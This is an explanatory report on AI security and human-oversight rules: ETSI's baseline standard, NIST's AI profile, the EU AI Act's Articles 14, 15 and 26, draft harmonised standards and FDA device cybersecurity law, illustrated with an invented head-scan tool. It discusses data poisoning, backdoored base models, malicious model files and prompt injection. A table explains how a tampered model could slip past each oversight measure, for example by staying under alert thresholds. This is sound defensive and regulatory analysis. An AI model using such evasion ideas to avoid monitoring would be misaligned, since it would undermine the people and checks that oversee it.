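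A medical vendor could use the same reasoning to choose an undocumented base model that finds more bleeds. The written justification would give the hospital a chance to object, though it would not make the model safer. The hospital can object only if it knows about the base model. If the vendor sells the tool but does not operate it, the duty to justify the model falls on the hospital. The vendor must keep records of how it designed the system, but only "should" pass them on. A hospital could therefore have to justify a component that its vendor has never mentioned, unless the purchase contract requires the vendor to disclose it.

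The requirement to follow secure processes is also vague, because the standard doesn't define them and the documents it refers to are now optional. A company could have met all six requirements and still installed one of the malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026. The releases came from the project's official page on PyPI, so their hashes would have matched, and re-evaluating a model would not have revealed password-stealing code in the software around it. Another provision requires developers to publish hashes, but only for the model components they share.

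The standard requires notice of updates but sets no minimum period. The guide suggests at least a month's notice, with a trial version that users can test for at least a month. A hospital could use that time to run the new version on old scans and see which results change. A poisoned model, however, needs replacing at once. The standard allows this, since an hour's notice would meet the requirement, but it also allows an hour's notice for a routine update.

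### Enabling human responsibility

Principle 4 is much weaker, with only one "shall" in five provisions. Developers and operators should build in ways for people to oversee the system, and developers should make its outputs easy to assess, for example by making them explainable. Developers should also verify that the system contains the security controls specified by whoever controls the data. Both groups should tell users which uses are prohibited.

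The one requirement applies "where human oversight is a risk control". In that case, developers, operators or both shall design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through oversight. The company's own risk assessment determines whether the requirement applies, so an assessor should start there. If the vendor of the head-scan tool argues that missed bleeds are an acceptable risk because a radiologist reads every scan, it is relying on oversight and has to verify the measures that support her. If its argument doesn't rely on the radiologist, it needs another way to deal with missed bleeds.

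The requirement is also limited to technical measures. These can give a radiologist a working override button and show her the scan beside the score. That helps with two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight, being able to change the outcome and knowing enough to do so. Technical measures do much less about exhaustion or a department that rewards speed. A hospital could meet the requirement and still assign each radiologist more scans than she can read properly.

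The guide goes further than the standard and recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes. When a chatbot books appointments, a person can cancel them afterwards. When it offers customers personalised packages, a person approves each offer first because the legal risks are higher. The guide also warns against screens that condition people to click "approve".

The guide's most useful advice is to test regularly how accurate the overseers' decisions are and how well the system helps them understand and respond to its outputs. This is similar to the experiments with radiologists and planted errors. But the guide calls such testing a "nice to have" for the small organisation in one of its scenarios, and several of its examples cover only cases the AI has flagged, such as suspicious payments or job applicants marked as unsuitable.

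An assessor who copied those examples for the head-scan tool would test only scans with a mark on them. In the Nottingham mammography study, the readers had more trouble with cancers the tool had not marked. A better test would include scans with unmarked bleeds, and would also count wrong overrides and late corrections. The guide recommends tools that estimate which factors led to an output. Explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias, so an assessor should test whether people catch more errors with them than without.

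The European Standard already refers readers to TS 104 216, a separate ETSI document for assessors. ETSI was still developing that document in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK.

### The American profile and overlays

In the United States, NIST is adding AI to security documents that many organisations already use. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, eight days after ETSI adopted its standard. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and discussed the draft at a workshop that month. An initial public draft was to follow, according to a law firm's note by Farmer and Abutouq.

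The profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of results that an organisation's security work should achieve. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the draft goes through these results and suggests what to consider for AI under the headings Secure, Detect and Thwart. A company can use these suggestions to set priorities, but they are not requirements that an assessor could mark as met or failed.

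NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to one type of system by selecting the relevant controls and adding details. The AI overlays draw on SP 800-53, a catalogue that US federal agencies already have to use. NIST scheduled an update on the overlays for the January workshop. For companies that sell to the government, the overlays could become more important than the profile, because agencies can make controls a condition of a contract.

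Both older documents cover supply-chain risk, the framework in one category and the catalogue in a whole family of controls. Neither has an equivalent for people who check an AI system's outputs. The framework's "oversight" category is about managers reviewing the organisation's security strategy. Any advice on people such as radiologists or control-room operators therefore has to come from the new AI material. ETSI's standard has a principle on the subject, though most of it is recommended rather than required.

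Companies that work in both markets may not have to start from scratch. ETSI reports in *A world first* (2026) that it has mapped its requirements to NIST's profile and to Singapore's guidelines on AI security.

### Adoption

Some countries adopted the European Standard quickly. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, according to EVS, the national standards body, and iTeh Standards lists Slovenia's as published on 6 January 2026. Adoption puts the text in a country's national catalogue and obliges its standards body to withdraw conflicting standards, but it does not show that any hospital or factory uses the standard.

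The standard could spread through purchasing. An organisation that follows it must investigate any outside provider it works with, and is advised to make sure that the provider follows the standard too. If a large hospital group applied this to its vendors, and they applied it to theirs, the requirements would reach companies that had never chosen to adopt them. This would work best for paid suppliers, because the volunteers who maintain a free software package have no contract with the hospital group and little reason to fill in its compliance forms.

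Official documents, including the 2025 principles for AI in industrial plants, also refer to ETSI's work. ETSI says the standard can support the security provisions of the EU's AI Act. But EVS lists no EU directive or regulation for it, and companies that follow it do not get the presumption of legal compliance that a harmonised standard provides. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards organisations, are drafting the standards meant to provide that presumption.

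The UK's DSIT (2025) promised to update the original code to match ETSI's final text. Because the wording on supply chains and human responsibility did not change, a British company that already follows those two principles would have nothing new to do.

### Physical safety

The baseline covers every kind of AI and contains little about physical safety. The guide's scenarios are chatbots, fraud detection and language models, none of which controls equipment. Its hospital example is a chatbot that gives general health advice and schedules appointments.

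Some provisions are poorly suited to systems whose failure can injure people. The standard recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", such as a backup of a model from before an attack. That is enough for a chatbot, but a patient on a ventilator cannot wait for a backup to load and needs a failsafe that takes over immediately. Operators must also choose their security controls partly by cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A shop can reasonably decide how many chatbot errors to accept, but in a hospital the patients bear most of the risk, and they may accept much less of it than the operator would.

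No category in the standard clearly covers those patients. They are not end-users, because they do not use the tool. The standard also has a category called "affected entities", but defines it as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or decisions based on them. Read literally, this definition excludes a patient whose doctor sent her home because the tool missed a bleed. The wording looks like a drafting mistake, but it appears in all three versions.

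Sector standards are usually expected to add what the baseline lacks. DSIT's consultation left AI safety to other parts of government, and DSIT describes its security codes as a series ranging from advice for every organisation to advice for particular products and fields. This division is sensible because rules detailed enough for a ventilator would burden a shop that only wants a chatbot, and the engineers who know how ventilators fail are more likely to work on medical-device standards than on ETSI's committee.

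But the answer applies only in sectors whose standards already deal with AI, and the agencies behind the industrial principles warned that international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT environments. ETSI's planned report, TR 104 159, does not fill that gap because it will apply the 13 principles to generative AI, with a focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright (ETSI, 2026).

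## The EU AI Act: legal duties and draft standards for oversight and security

ETSI's standard is voluntary, but the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will bind anyone who sells or professionally uses a high-risk AI system in the EU. A company that sells such a system must design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14) and it withstands attacks (Article 15). An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to suitable people (Article 26). In the Act's terms, the vendor of the head-scan tool is a provider and the hospital is a deployer.

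None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were late.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A safety-critical system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The head-scan tool meets this test because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device and requires approval from a notified body, an organisation officially authorised to assess products.

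A system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include serving as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The Act does not cover AI systems made only for military purposes.

Much therefore depends on the term "safety component", which the Omnibus redefined. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The failure test matters because the provider decides the intended purpose. The firm that supplies the water utility's alarm summaries could describe them as a way to save operators time, but the summaries would still qualify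 if leaving out a chlorine warning would endanger the public.

The model that predicts generator failures is harder to classify. Its purpose is to cut downtime and costs, and an independent vibration cut-out should protect people if the model misses a fault. But the definition also covers danger to property, and a missed fault can wreck a generator. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification also address the role of human oversight and complex or interconnected systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

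A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still argue that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, though the Omnibus shortened the registration form.

The Omnibus moved machinery into the group of products, such as cars, trains and aircraft, to which most of the Act does not directly apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

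| Invented example | Reason it may be high-risk | Likely status | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-scan tool | Medical device | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Alarm summaries at the water utility | Water supply | High-risk if a missing alarm would endanger people | 2 December 2027 |
| Prediction of generator failures | Electricity supply | Arguable | 2 December 2027, if high-risk |
| AI that stops a factory robot when someone comes near | Machinery | High-risk, with duties set by machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

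The Commission may also limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on oversight and security, for products such as medical devices if another EU law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to decide where to do this, so the vendor of the head-scan tool does not yet know exactly which requirements it will have to meet.

### Article 14: what an overseer must be able to do

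Article 14 binds the provider, and the Omnibus did not change it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build a measure into the product, such as a stop button, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain scans.

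The provider must deliver the system in a form that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | With the head-scan tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The radiologist knows which bleeds the tool tends to miss and can see whether its scores have changed over time |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a scan without a mark may reassure her wrongly |
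| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 70 per cent means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can report a bleed that the tool did not mark, and correct a report that has already gone out |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can switch the tool off, and the scans return to the ordinary queue |

The words "in a safe state" matter most for equipment such as ventilators, where a conventional controller has to take over at once.

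The requirement to monitor for anomalies covers tampering in principle. In practice it helps only if the tampering produces something an overseer could notice.

Article 14 specifies how many people must check an output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. The Act has no equivalent requirement for a scan that a tool has marked as clear.

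### Article 26: what the deployer owes

The hospital must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them in that role. It must monitor the tool and tell its staff about it before introducing it at work. If the hospital has reason to think the tool endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the vendor.

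The hospital must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. That is short compared with the time it could take to discover an attack on training data. In the scenario Abtahi and colleagues imagined, years pass before anyone finds out why a tool misses cancers. If the hospital had deleted its older logs by then, it would struggle to work out which patients to call back.

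Article 26 covers more of the conditions for effective oversight than ETSI's standard does. It requires overseers to have authority, which lets a radiologist change the outcome, and training, which helps her know when to do so. But the Act does not limit how many scans she must read in an hour, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A regulator could argue that an exhausted radiologist lacks the "necessary support" the article requires, though nobody has yet tested that argument.

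The Omnibus weakened a broader duty to train staff that applies to every AI system. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures that support this learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems is unchanged.

### Article 15(5) and the Cyber Resilience Act

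Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training, such as a base model;
- inputs designed to make the model err, such as a scan with faint added noise;
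- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model itself.

Some attacks fit this wording badly. A technician at a partner hospital who adds false labels has permission to use the data, so it is debatable whether he is an "unauthorised" third party. The specific reference to data poisoning is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so a regulator would probably rely on it instead. The LiteLLM malware also fits badly, because it stole passwords without changing the software's outputs.

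The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, deals more directly with ordinary software. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also take care when choosing third-party components, including open-source ones, list at least the top-level components in an SBOM, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

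If a high-risk AI system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so the company does not have to prove the same thing twice. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus copied it into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

A vendor that uses the shortcut still has to address data poisoning, even though most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements suit conventional software, because its formal declaration has to show the level of protection that Article 15 requires. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's introductory text, makers of high-risk AI should also consider data poisoning when they assess risks.

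The firm that supplies the water utility could use this shortcut, but the vendor of the head-scan tool could not. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aircraft because they have their own laws. The vendor therefore has to show compliance with Article 15 as part of its medical-device assessment.

### Who owes what along the chain

| Party | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
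| Component supplier | A company that licenses a base model or labels scans | Agree in writing to give the provider the information, technical access and help it needs |
| Supplier of free, open-source components | Volunteers who maintain a software package | No written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model |
| Provider | The vendor of the head-scan tool | Meet Articles 9 to 15, run a quality system, have the product assessed, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents |
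| Deployer | The hospital | Follow the instructions, assign and support overseers, keep logs, and suspend a dangerous system |
| Anyone who rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system | A hospital that retrains the tool on its own scans | May take on all the provider's duties |

The original Act required a written agreement but left this duty out of its list of offences with fixed maximum fines. The Omnibus added it, so a breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and mid-sized companies, whichever is lower). The fine applies to "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers, importers and distributors, but not a contractor that only labels scans. The fine may therefore fall on the vendor for failing to get an agreement, and not on the contractor that refused to sign one.

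The open-source exemption spares volunteers from negotiating with every company that uses their software, but it also covers many of the components that attackers have used. LiteLLM's open-source library is exempt, and so are most small, specialised models released under an open licence on Hugging Face. The vendor remains responsible for the finished product, so it has to check these components without any legal right to the maintainers' help.

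A hospital that retrains the tool could become its provider if the change is substantial. The original vendor must then hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the tool fails, and give access for testing. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception suits a company that sells a general chatbot and does not want it used for diagnosis. A hospital that used it for diagnosis anyway would have a provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

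### The draft standard on human oversight

A provider may meet Articles 14 and 15 in any way it can justify. If it follows a harmonised standard, it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The European Commission explains that public authorities then have to prove otherwise. CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards in ten areas, including human oversight and cybersecurity.

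A standard matters especially for infrastructure, because the Act lets the provider of an AI system for a water or power supply assess its own product, while a notified body will examine the head-scan tool. Without a standard, the provider would largely decide both what is required and what evidence shows that the product meets the requirement.

DIN, the German standards body, published the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Only the contents page is free to read, and the full draft costs at least €105.20. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not how well a provider must perform on them.

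DIN's contents page places oversight within risk management, beginning with risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", presumably how long a person has to act before a wrong output does harm. An engineer may have 30 days after a prediction of bearing failure, a radiologist perhaps an hour after a missed bleed, and a nurse a minute or two after a ventilator fault. A provider that worked out these times would have to admit where its oversight plan was unrealistic.

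A separate clause covers cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. For example, equipment that disconnects a power line after a fault must act within a fraction of a second, so no operator could approve or veto each action. A sensible rule would require an automatic failsafe in such cases, with people reviewing the system's decisions later. Another clause, on overload and conflict, could apply when one operator has to handle several alarms at once.

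The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories.

| Measure | Possible use with the head-scan tool | How a tampered model could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A safety officer compares each month's scores with the final diagnoses | The first patients come to harm before the review |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Software warns staff if the share of marked scans suddenly falls | The attacker targets too few patients to set off the warning |
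| Continuous monitoring | A duty radiologist watches the queue throughout the shift | A missing mark looks the same as a healthy scan |

None of the three headings clearly covers a radiologist who must approve every report before it goes out. The draft may treat this approval as continuous monitoring. It explicitly addresses blocking unreviewed outputs only for biometric identification, where the Act requires two people to confirm a match.

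The section on automation bias has one clause on awareness and another on testing. The testing clause goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. Both clauses and the next section start on page 21, so the two clauses together take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for the rules on biometric identification. A short clause can still require a demanding test, such as an experiment with planted errors like those on radiologists, but it leaves little room to specify how many errors to plant, what kinds, or how many the overseers must catch.

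Four more clauses cover functions to disregard, override and reverse an output and to reach a safe state. Reversal is often the hardest of these to provide in a physical system. An operator at a waterworks can disregard a suggested chlorine dose or override it with another, but restoring the old setting will not bring back water that has already reached people's homes. A provider that lists "reverse" among its safeguards should therefore have to state how long reversal remains possible.

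The draft also limits how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. Depending on its wording, this limit could stop a vendor from selling a tool that misses many bleeds and telling hospitals to check every scan.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been developing their own guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was still a draft in early 2025. Following the final version would not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless European bodies adopted it and the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Guidance also consists of recommendations, which are difficult to use as a legal test. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit the Act, but it asked for a new European standard on quality management because the existing international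 one had different goals.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, dates from May 2026. A free sample contains the introduction, the scope, the full table of contents and most of the definitions, but none of the requirements. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is good enough.

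For each kind of attack, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, following the verbs in Article 15(5). "Control" here means limiting the consequences over time. The measures in the table are examples of what a vendor could do.

| | False labels in the head-scan tool's training data | A backdoor in its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept scans only from hospitals that record who labelled them | Choose a developer that documents its training and signs its files |
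| Detect | Have a second radiologist relabel a sample | Compare the tool's answers with those of a version built on another base model |
| Respond | Withdraw the tool and warn the hospitals | Withdraw the tool and warn the hospitals |
| Resolve | Remove the false labels and retrain | Rebuild the tool on a clean base model |
| Control | Have radiologists read each scan before they see the score | Have radiologists read each scan before they see the score |

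Thinking through all five steps is useful because vendors tend to concentrate on prevention. A vendor that could not contact every hospital, or had no record of which scans it used to train each model, would discover this while preparing its documents instead of during an attack.

The draft defines a "model deserialization attack" as one in which malicious code runs when a program loads or executes a model. This definition covers the malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. The draft also counts system prompts and other settings as part of a system's configuration, so an assessor could ask about a changed chat template. It defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that hides instructions in a document the model will read.

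The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, although it notes that AI systems depend on it. A vendor could therefore meet prEN 18282 in full and still install a malicious software package. The Cyber Resilience Act fills this gap for many products, but the vendor of the head-scan tool has to rely on medical-device rules and general security standards.

The chapter on testing covers poisoning resistance, attacks with misleading inputs, confidentiality, and exercises in which testers combine several methods as a real attacker would. It also sets out when in a system's life to test and has a clause on acceptance criteria. A vendor could test poisoning resistance by adding 250 false labels to a copy of its training data without telling the staff who check it, then seeing whether they notice and whether a model trained on that copy misbehaves. This would measure the vendor's defences, but it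 would not show that the model on sale is free of backdoors.

The draft allows for this uncertainty by stating that providers cannot eliminate every risk and letting them replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable, since the best-tested scanner for backdoors works only on language models. But the draft's effectiveness will depend heavily on how critically an assessor reads the justification, and a provider of AI for a water supply may be its own assessor.

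### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The cybersecurity draft reached the public comment stage on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than planned.

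The same timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date when Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus, which is probably a mistake. The Official Journal dates the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, to 8 July 2026, and the final text records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for systems listed in Annex III and by 12 months for regulated products. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a law professor who considers the Act too demanding, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only bought itself time. This is fair for Articles 14, 15 and 26, whose wording has not changed, but it understates the new definition of a safety component, the new fines and the different treatment of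 machinery.

The delay will have effects after it ends, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market by then. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the head-scan tool before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Articles 14 and 15, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption lets hospitals keep tools that work, but it also gives vendors a reason to put off redesigning a poor review screen. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant design change.

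Only one of the standards, EN 18286, was finished by October 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to design, check and monitor its products. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had published it by 30 July, when they announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

The standard is also cited in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* identifies the decision as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and says it took effect on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The parliamentary timeline gives October as the publication date, presumably because it uses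 the citation date.

EN 18286 is a standard for managing an organisation, and it mentions human oversight and cybersecurity in that context. A vendor can use it to show that it has a procedure for testing whether radiologists catch the tool's errors, but would need something like prEN 18229-3 to show that the radiologists catch enough of them.

The cybersecurity standard is due to be published on 12 January 2027. The Commission must then check that it fits the Act before citing it. If this took about three months, as it did for EN 18286, providers of AI for water and power supplies would have the cited standard in April, less than eight months before their duties begin. The oversight draft entered its comment period three months later than the cybersecurity draft, so providers may have less time with the oversight standard.

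Late standards also limit some manufacturers' choices. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only when harmonised standards, or official specifications that replace them, cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Until then, it has to pay an outside body to assess the product. Notified bodies that already assess such products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

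The drafting process has drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's highest court had ruled in March 2024, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public had an overriding interest in seeing them. That ruling helps people read finished standards, but a patients' group that wants to influence the test for automation bias needs to see the draft.

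### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable

The best-known objection to laws like Article 14 is that people cannot provide the oversight these laws require. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that the evidence gives little reason to think people can oversee algorithms in these ways, because they follow bad advice and often override good advice.

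Green argued more broadly that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. It reassures the public about an algorithm that an agency should never have adopted, which makes the algorithm look legitimate. When something goes wrong, it also lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

By this argument, a hospital might reject a head-scan tool that misses one bleed in ten, but accept the same tool because a radiologist checks its output. If she is busy and the tool leaves a bleed unmarked, her review may add little protection, but she will still have signed the report.

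A defender of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of its requirements. The provider must also manage risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and under Article 14, oversight deals particularly with the risks that remain after those steps. Many of the government policies Green examined came without such product rules. This reply works only if assessors judge accuracy separately from oversight. If a vendor can describe missed bleeds as an acceptable risk because someone checks the scans, Green's objection applies in full.

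Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that awareness is hard to enforce and may not change what people do. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan supports the second point. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias depends partly on working conditions that the deployer controls.

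Awareness is only one item on Article 14's list, and the article begins by requiring that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could argue that a tool fails this requirement if trained radiologists miss most of its errors, however many warnings the vendor gives them. But the Act does not specify how many errors overseers must catch, so the vendor could reply that its tool is as easy to oversee as any other on the market.

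Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the harmonised standards to draw on research into automation bias. The testing clause in prEN 18229-3 could do this by requiring providers to report how many errors overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. There is good reason to test twice, once with the vendor's own participants and again with the hospital's staff under their normal workload, because a vendor might object that it cannot promise a result that depends on a hospital's staffing. The draft standard could require the first test. Article 26 does not clearly require the second, but the Commission could recommend it in the guidelines that the Omnibus now requires it to write on that article.

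In a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", Laux proposed designing institutions to account for the unreliability of human overseers. His principles include collective decisions and limited terms of office, so that nobody has to trust a single overseer. A hospital could apply this idea by rotating the people who review its AI tool's errors and having another department check their work.

Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. The AI Act's closest equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which some deployers must describe their oversight measures before using a system. It would not help in either of the main examples here, because the assessment does not cover AI used as a safety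 component in critical infrastructure, including water supply, or systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

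## Medical devices: security conditions for sale in the United States

The AI Act's security duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, but the United States already makes security a condition of sale for those that could connect to the internet. Since 29 March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before they can sell such a device, what software it contains and how they will deal with security flaws found later.

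### What the law requires

The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* applies to any "cyber device", meaning a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the internet condition broadly. Its current guidance for companies, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), includes devices with a USB or serial port, even if the company never meant them to go online. The head-scan tool runs in a data centre and sends its scores over a network, so it clearly qualifies.

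A company that applies to sell a cyber device must:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including how it will disclose them;
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure;
- release patches, on a regular schedule for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
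- give the FDA an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software.

The FDA counts a device maker's update servers among the related systems, so a maker whose releases were as easy to hijack as LiteLLM's would struggle to show reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

The duties in section 524B begin when a device's maker applies to the FDA. They do not cover a scanner the FDA cleared in 2021 until its maker changes it enough to need a new submission. But Congress left intact the FDA's older powers over the safety of such devices.

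### What happens when a submission falls short

The FDA can stop an incomplete submission before anyone reviews the device. According to Blue Goat Cyber, which sells help with these submissions, the FDA began refusing to accept applications that did not meet section 524B on 1 October 2023. The company's *FDA cybersecurity guidance* says that missing information can now put a submission on hold during technical screening, while reviewers usually raise other gaps later.

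The head-scan tool would probably take the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Weak security can lead the FDA to reject that claim. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. Reviewers would ask for more test data, and if the data were inadequate, they would probably find that the software was not equivalent, so the company could not sell it by this route. Copying the security of an older product is risky because the FDA also considers threats that have appeared since.

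A company that stops maintaining its security processes or fails to release the required patches after a device is sold commits a "prohibited act", for which the FDA can take it to court. Poor security instructions can also make a device "misbranded", which is a separate offence.

### The February 2026 guidance

Section 524B is less than a page long, so companies look to the FDA's guidance for details. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, replaced one from June 2025. According to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, the revisions included aligning the text with new quality management rules, which are based largely on the international standard ISO 13485.

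The guidance is not binding, and a company may satisfy the law in another way. In practice, reviewers judge submissions against the guidance, so a company that departs from it has to persuade them that its own method is as good.

For each component in the SBOM, the FDA asks the company to state whether it is still maintained and when support will end. The company should also list every known vulnerability, assess how each could affect patients, and plan how to replace any component that loses its supplier's support. It should give hospitals the SBOM in a machine-readable format and keep it up to date.

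The FDA also recommends assessing security risks separately from ordinary safety risks. Since past failures do not predict attacks, the security assessment covers how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness.

### Whether an SBOM covers weights and training data

Section 524B refers to software components, but neither it nor the FDA's guidance on SBOMs mentions model weights or training data. The guidance relies on an October 2021 list of baseline fields, which predates both CISA's 2026 list and the G7 list for AI.

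A company could argue that weights count as software, because the FDA cites a definition that includes "data stored in hardware". But the FDA uses that definition to decide which devices the law covers, and does not say whether the data must be listed. The vendor of the head-scan tool could reasonably list its base model as an off-the-shelf component, with a name and version. The training scans would be much harder to describe as software components, since they never leave the vendor's computers.

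If researchers discovered that a public collection of head scans had been poisoned, hospitals could not use an ordinary SBOM to learn which tools were trained on it. The FDA could close this gap without a new act of Congress, because section 524B lets it add requirements by regulation.

### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA addresses training data in a separate draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it published on 7 January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA put the final version in the second tier of an earlier list of priorities. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for the coming year. The draft had therefore been neither finalized nor replaced almost two years after it appeared.

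The FDA's draft guidance covers the whole life of an AI device, from collecting data to monitoring performance after sale. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the risks that makers of cyber devices should address. They include data poisoning, stealing a model or working out its training data, inputs designed to fool the model, and data leaks. Also listed are bias, overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) and declining performance. These last three often arise without an attacker, so a vendor that finds one has to work out whether an attacker caused it.

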